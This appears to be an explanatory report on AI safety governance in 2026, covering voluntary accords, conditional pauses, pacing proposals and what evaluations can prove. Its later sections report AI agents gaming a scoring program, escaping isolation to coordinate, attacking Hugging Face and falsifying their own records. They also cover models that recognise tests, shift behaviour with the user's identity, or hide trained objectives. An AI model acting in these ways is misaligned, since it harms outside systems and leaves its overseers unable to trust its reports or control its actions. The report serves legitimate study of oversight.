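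Sacks objects that the legal support would eventually follow. On a podcast in August he called the idea a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", as Benzinga (2026) reported. He expected voluntary standards to become law, and regulators to apply the same standards to open and closed models. That would be hard on developers of open models, who cannot monitor the people using them. Sacks is probably right that a successful standards body would be given legal powers. People who want regulation may see that as an advantage, because lawmakers could adopt rules that the industry had already tried. But in the September interview Sacks called audit standards a good idea, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

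Musk has suggested that rival companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to find faults. However, they also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and to copy what they see.

Voluntary agreements must also comply with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Companies can usually share a safety test, but a joint promise to delay new models would be riskier. Amodei asked the government for an exemption so that companies could discuss slowing down together. Sacks opposed this, saying that companies should not bargain over a duty they already have. Without an exemption, companies have more freedom to agree on inspections than on slowing development.

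### What makes a promise hold

An agreement without legal force is most likely to hold when it has few parties, when each can see whether the others are keeping it, and when breaking it has serious consequences. American nuclear power companies met all three conditions after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, knowing that another accident could ruin the whole industry. Chief executives learned how their plants compared. A poor rating could raise insurance costs, and a public regulator could shut a plant down.

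The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had many members and, at first, no outside inspections or penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

The White House accord's main strength is that it has only six parties. Six companies can easily meet, and they agreed to do so regularly to update their standards. But the accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. If a company outside the accord gains customers by spending less on safety, the signatories will have a reason to do the same.

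Outsiders will see only some breaches. Journalists can easily ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they cannot easily tell whether its internal team is any good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings through that report rather than through OpenAI's controls. The government has been secretive too. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the still-confidential voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models.

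The accord's greatest weakness is enforcement, since a company that misses a deadline faces bad publicity but no fine. Bad publicity may put some pressure on companies, since 73% of Americans polled in September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The threat of a law could add pressure, but Trump weakened it on the day he signed the accord by promising "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove favouritism, but it makes the administration a less convincing enforcer.

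Existing law can indirectly penalize companies that break voluntary agreements. American regulators can act against companies that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. A company might therefore pay more for lying about an audit than for never having one.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have models tested before release, partly by outsiders, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish reports on significant new models. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting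 weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only public evidence counted, so a company that scored zero may still have had good security, but outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its word.

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by a summit in France the following February. They also agreed to define the level at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty organisations eventually signed, according to Longterm Wiki.

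By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. They included most of the leading American developers, so the deadline probably had some effect. But xAI had published only a draft, which applied to future models and not those it was already building. That same month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but didn't publish a safety report on it until several weeks later. Sixty British members of Parliament later accused Google of breaking its promises, which Google denied. Neither xAI nor Google was penalized.

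The new accord improves on these commitments by making an internal team and a board committee responsible for results. Some companies were already doing much of what it requires, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, so it may have the most effect on those that were doing little. The earlier record suggests that most of the six will hire an auditor on time, because the task is simple and everyone can see whether they have done it. The record gives much less reason to expect good internal controls. Outsiders can judge those controls only if the companies let their auditors publish their findings.

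## The case for slowing down or stopping when tests require it

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed on who should check their controls but not on which findings would require them to stop. People who hold the middle view want to decide in advance which test results would slow or stop development.

### How a conditional pause works

The idea of a conditional pause gained support in 2023 as an alternative to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a halt regardless of how existing models performed in tests. Supporters preferred to pause only once a model showed a dangerous ability.

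Suppose the worry is that a model could escape by copying itself to computers that its developer does not control. A conditional pause would need five things:

1. A threshold. Evaluators might divide the escape into ten smaller tasks, such as renting a server, and treat eight tasks done reliably as too many.
2. A test. Evaluators try the model on the tasks during and after training, and work hard to get its best performance.
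3. A required safeguard. A model above the threshold might need monitoring that would catch an escape attempt, and security that would keep its weights from leaving.
4. A stop. If a model crosses the threshold and the safeguard is missing, the developer stops training stronger models.
5. A rule for resuming. The developer starts again once it has shown that the safeguard works.

The threshold has to leave a margin for progress between tests. If a model becomes dangerous when it can do all ten tasks, and models gain up to three tasks between one test and the next, a threshold of eight is too high, because a model that can do seven could pass one test and be able to do all ten by the next. With a threshold of seven, the same model would fail the first test, before it became dangerous.

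The main advantage of waiting to pause until tests require it is that researchers can study stronger models, which may teach them more about alignment. Clear evidence of danger could also persuade more people to support a pause, and for longer. Companies would find the rule easier to accept because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing, and few people would openly defend building a system that had failed a reasonable safety test.

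An immediate pause is simpler to explain than a conditional one and gives companies fewer opportunities to manipulate it. It also avoids the risk that the test misses the danger and the pause never begins. Supporters of a conditional pause assume that a developer can safely train a model before testing it. People who fear that a model could be dangerous as soon as it runs reject that assumption. Governments may also need years to set up a system that can enforce a stop, and a model might cross the threshold before they finish.

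### What became of the company policies

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Anthropic borrowed the structure from biology laboratories, where more dangerous germs require stricter precautions. It promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate for their abilities.

The policies had some effect. For example, they led developers to add safeguards against biological weapons to new models in 2025. But this was the easier part of the promise, since adding a filter costs a company much less than stopping development.

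Companies weakened their promises to stop as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it said it would do so openly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued. Anthropic had also found that tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company would struggle to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

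Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler criticism is that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as keeping it was getting harder. Kaplan's argument against one company stopping alone is serious, but every other company can make it too, and none will stop if they all do.

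OpenAI kept its thresholds but did not stop when a model crossed one. In September 2026 it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to a California State Senate press release. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. The company evidently judged its safeguards good enough, and no outsider had the power to overrule it.

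OpenAI has stopped training when its models misbehaved. In August it halted training on one advanced model and slowed its work on others because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). In September it paused training of its most advanced models, just after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

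About a week later, OpenAI also postponed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions resemble conditional pauses, since evidence of problems led to a stop and resuming depended on better safeguards. They also show that a leading company will sometimes accept the drawbacks of stopping. But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. With a published threshold and an outside judge, other people could have checked that decision.

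### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In two essays on pacing, published in September and November 2026, Amodei argues that companies should slow down before tests force them to stop. In the first, he says that current models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive people, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have real faults to examine. He thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

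Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators to confirm that it was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei expects some steps to be much harder than others and does not insist that they happen in order.

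In November Amodei turned this plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Eli Lifland goes through them in detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and advocates slowing it.

The first three principles extend the inspection proposals Amodei made in June. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it and again when they began using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release after following a defined procedure meant to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

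The speed limit, a newer proposal, applies to recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei describes as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data or to make their chips work more efficiently. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models would build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks no company should attempt it. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

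Under the fifth principle, the law could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be a conditional pause with legal force, which the company policies never had.

Amodei nevertheless calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deny people its benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise is also a conditional pause, but a very loose one, because he attaches no test to it and Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

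Some critics doubt that he wants to slow down. After Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown or pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic had said little about how a slowdown would work, except that the leading companies would have to join and credibly show that they had slowed. Its later decisions are better evidence of its intentions than the June statement.

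### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, says in one place that Anthropic was holding back the release of its next model and in another that it was delaying pre-training. Amodei's essay describes a delay to pre-training. The distinction matters because a company that has postponed one pre-training run can still sell its existing models, improve them through post-training and continue its research.

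A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one group of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic let them see its earlier training schedule and publish what they found.

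Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step. The legal wait he proposes would be four to six times as long.

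### How much time the delays buy

A six-week delay won't necessarily postpone dangerous AI by six weeks. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last column gives the median estimates, and the range of possible results is wide.

| Measure | What has to wait | Length | Purpose | Estimated delay to dangerous abilities |
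|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Until OpenAI was confident in its new safeguards | To prevent more unauthorised behaviour | No estimate |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic's experimental wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
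| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same, at every company the law covers | 60–90 days at first | To prevent full recursive self-improvement | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

The six-week delay has the smallest estimated effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can test new methods on smaller models and have them ready when pre-training begins. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

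The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new frontier model. For two weeks after a new model is ready, researchers must keep working with the older one instead of using the new one to improve its successor. This slows the next generation, and the delays add up as AI does more of the work. The estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the wait throughout the speedup in AI research, although the company has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

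Even the legal wait would be much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland's estimate is also generous, since it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them significant by itself.

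Defenders of these measures can reply that delay is only part of their purpose. Six weeks may be enough to close some serious security gaps before there are new weights to steal. A short wait also gives evaluators time to find faults in a model before it starts changing its successors, and an agency could extend the wait if they found something alarming. These are good reasons to adopt the measures, but they do little to show that alignment research would catch up in the time available.

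Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it would take to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks people can do it with the right choices, and he puts much of his emphasis on how carefully companies build and test their models. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development, and therefore an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiated. Work would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

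Lifland also doubts that tests should currently determine how fast AI advances, because the science of risk assessment is so immature that experts would often disagree about whether a model had met its safety conditions. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement. But to slow progress, Lifland prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, since officials could enforce such a limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

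A Californian bill combines such a limit with a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), both rules would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. During the wait, a company could test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The analysis is favourable, and its authors advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

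The bill would limit research to a given percentage of a company's computing power. If the figure were 30%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 of them for research. If it then bought another 100,000, it could use 60,000. Officials would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the total steady. The limit would also slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, and it would not stop a company from training a model that had already failed a test. A limit on computing to slow everyone down could work together with thresholds to stop particular models.

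### Why companies want shared limits

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But a company that keeps up its other research during the delay should lose less ground than these figures suggest.

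Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why a company that fears disaster might still refuse to stop. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

The answer changes if stopping might persuade the rival to slow down too. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. Anthropic should then stop if it has more than a two-thirds chance of persuading its rival. At exactly two-thirds, the chance of a good outcome is ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60%, or 80%, the same as if it had carried on. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows that the argument against stopping alone depends heavily on how rivals would respond.

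Amodei thinks companies influence one another a good deal, which he calls a "race to the top". When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts new hires, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set a good example when it is in second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat more than its rivals without losing all its influence.

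OpenAI also wants common rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

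One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

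Perplexity is easy to measure, and if every company used the same text, outsiders could compare their models. But perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for a pause, because post-training and longer computing time can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Models also passed people at predicting the next word years ago, so the score can't be used to tell when a model's general intelligence passes theirs. Altman and Brockman may partly recognise this, since they say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

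State legislators Bores, Gounardes and Didech had already asked companies to negotiate such rules together. In September, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, with compliance that third parties could verify. The New York State Assembly's version of the statement (2026) says that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build more capable systems. The legislators wanted companies to start immediately because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the framework as a substitute for laws.

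A voluntary framework would make it easier for each company to slow down, because its main rivals would be slowing down too. But companies would still be tempted to relax a threshold once a valuable model had crossed it, and they might agree to do so together. A law would make that harder, because legislators would have to change the threshold in public. According to Newsweek, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027.

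## What tests can show about a powerful model

Audits, testing laws and conditional pauses all need tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Evaluators have become good at showing that a model is dangerous but are much worse at showing that one is safe. Supporters of inspection and supporters of a pause disagree about how much this matters.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

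Evaluators try to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. To measure ability, they give the model tasks and try to get its best performance, usually with the safeguards off. To learn about its tendencies, they put it in situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does. To test the safeguards, they pose as criminals and try to get help the model is supposed to refuse.

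A good result on one of these tests is little evidence of a good result on the others. A model might be able to break into a hospital's network and never do so on its own initiative, but still do it for a thief who finds the right wording. Another might refuse every thief but attack the hospital itself because the hospital's computers would help it achieve some harmless goal.

In practice the three are hard to separate. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that cheats may get a high score without having the skill, so the test can overstate its ability. The cheating is also evidence of a bad tendency, which the test was not designed to measure.

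### Proving that an ability exists

In December 2026, AISI got a clear answer on whether a model could break into a well-protected system without human help. It had spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to find out. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak point. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs but typically took almost three times as long. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour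 AISI had not seen before in its simulations.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-built network that nobody is watching. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could beat an alert security team, and no evidence about whether a criminal could get the public version to attempt an attack.

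AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". Now that a model solves it every time, the test can show that a later model is faster or cheaper, but not how much harder a network it could break into.

### Why failure proves less

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, evaluators who ran only three attempts would have seen all of them fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). They could then have reported that no model was able to finish the attack.

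A test can underestimate a model's ability if the model gets too little computing time. Evaluators usually limit how much compute an agent can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of AI progress. Better tools or instructions can also bring out skills that the first testers missed, and a model might deliberately do badly. A score is therefore best read as a minimum, unless the model cheated to get it.

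An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although copies of it had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. The two results are consistent, because a stronger model did most of the work in that attack and the target was different. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy did not mean it was harmless.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released Astra. Its safety policy has a "critical" level for models that can, for example, attack well-defended systems in new ways when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it stepped up its testing of safeguards. Treating an uncertain result as positive is a cautious way to use a test that cannot prove a capability is absent. But a sceptic can almost always find some remaining doubt, so a company or regulator has to decide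 how much is acceptable.

### What 10,000 clean trials prove

For tendencies and safeguards, evaluators can put a number on the doubt. Suppose a model fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

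(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
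|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | About 3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | About 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | About 300 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | About 3 |

Running 10,000 trials without a failure cannot, on its own, rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. A company can tolerate 30,000 rude answers, but if a single failure could start a pandemic, the trials fall far short of showing that the model is safe.

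More trials would lower the bound, but long tasks make each trial expensive. Testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure to bring it down to one failure in 100 million uses. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, those trials would cost about $50 billion.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only in an unusual situation that comes up once in a million uses. A random sample of 10,000 trials would have about a 1% chance of including it, whereas 100 million real uses would include it about 100 times. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for such situations. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that finds ways to bypass the safeguards of even the best-defended systems, and each bypass works on many different requests.

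Good evaluators therefore search for failures instead of sampling at random. This finds faults much faster, but it makes the failure rate harder to estimate. Anthropic advises caution about the rates in its own audits, because its researchers were looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. If such a search finds nothing, no simple formula like 3/n can measure how reassuring that is, because it depends on how good the searchers were.

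### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Even the bound in the table fails if a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. Of 10,000 trials without a failure, only the 100 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 34, which allows about 3 million failures in 100 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no bound.

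Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is common. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it inside six models with downloadable weights. They built a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. At the most informative layer of each model, the detector was given a random prompt of each kind and correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

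Another AI system read the models' answers and reasoning for signs that they knew they were in a test, and found none in at least 94% of cases. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, so evaluators who read only what a model writes could easily miss its awareness of being tested. However, benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, and the detector may have partly picked up those differences.

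In the more worrying example that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. They also note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evaluation awareness among the past year's key developments. That report warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as models become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict what happens in real use.

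A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence that recognition changes behaviour substantially is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one, only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they believed they were being observed. Another found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. Ordinary tests therefore probably still provide some useful information about how most current models ordinarily behave, but evaluators would need to know which models are the exceptions.

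### Who seems to be asking

A model may also respond to the apparent identity of its user. In *User awareness in frontier models*, a study Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude with 280 different user identities. Seventy belonged to well-known people in AI, including 23 safety researchers. Another 70 belonged to invented people with the same employers, 70 to celebrities from other fields, and 70 to ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. The researchers put each person's name, job and email address where Anthropic's coding tool would normally show the user's details.

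Claude then did four tasks that had nothing to do with the user's identity. It predicted what it would do in moral dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. With the well-known AI figures, its confidence in its predictions of its own behavior fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. It also graded answers slightly more harshly, by 0.11 points out of 10.

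These averages are small, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. Eight of the ten people with the largest effects were AI safety researchers.

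The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning (GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases), but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases. The newer models' behaviour still shifted, so monitors that read their reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

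Most of the shifts in the study were in what the models reported about themselves, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested. The study therefore does not show that models hide dangerous behaviour from safety researchers. Many tests of alignment use invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that appears only with a real person whom the model recognises. Testers may also find it hard to hide their identity. In April, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and despite precautions the agent worked out the institute's name and who one of its human operators was.

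### How much access helps

Auditors with enough access can examine a model's internal workings or training data as well as its behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic tested the value of such access in 2025. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated system that scores answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it.

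Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an outside customer might, and did not find it. This result is consistent with the case for giving auditors deep access, and an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, would provide little of the access that helped the successful teams. But one failure among four teams is weak evidence, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

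Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) later ran a larger experiment that complicates these findings. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers repeated it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

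| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that tries to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus the best tool, in which a second AI system writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool did not examine the model's internal workings. Tools that did helped with some of the easier models, but were of little use or even harmful with the harder ones. Sometimes a tool found a useful clue, but the investigator ignored it or could not tell it from noise. How much access helps therefore depends on how well auditors can use it.

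The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from examples and then received the tougher training not to admit it. The model in the 2025 experiment had also learned about its objective partly from documents, so the three successful teams may have had an easier task than a real auditor would.

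Success rates in real audits could be higher or lower than these. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and skilled people with stronger AI assistants might do much better. But the investigator also knew that every model was hiding something, and it could make ten guesses. An auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find, and would have trouble acting on ten suspicions, at least nine of which were wrong.

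### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability turned into a real attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The designers estimated that 30–40% of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and when agents could not find an honest solution, they began looking for ways to cheat.

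One agent found a way to leave messages for others. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some took charge of assigning work. Within hours, they had learned how to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring program worked so they could deceive it.

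OpenAI did not notice the attack until about a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data. An internal OpenAI alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

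The formula for clean trials assumes that each trial is independent, but in this incident one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Testing the same agents one at a time might have revealed many small attempts to cheat but no organised attack. Companies increasingly run agents in large groups, so testers need to examine the group as well as its members.

### What METR could and could not establish

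OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two members of METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at the company. They interviewed nine researchers and received the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the order of events, how the agents worked together and why they joined in. It corrects a common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. It also reports that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the cases examined. Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that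 the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and mainly targeted the scoring program.

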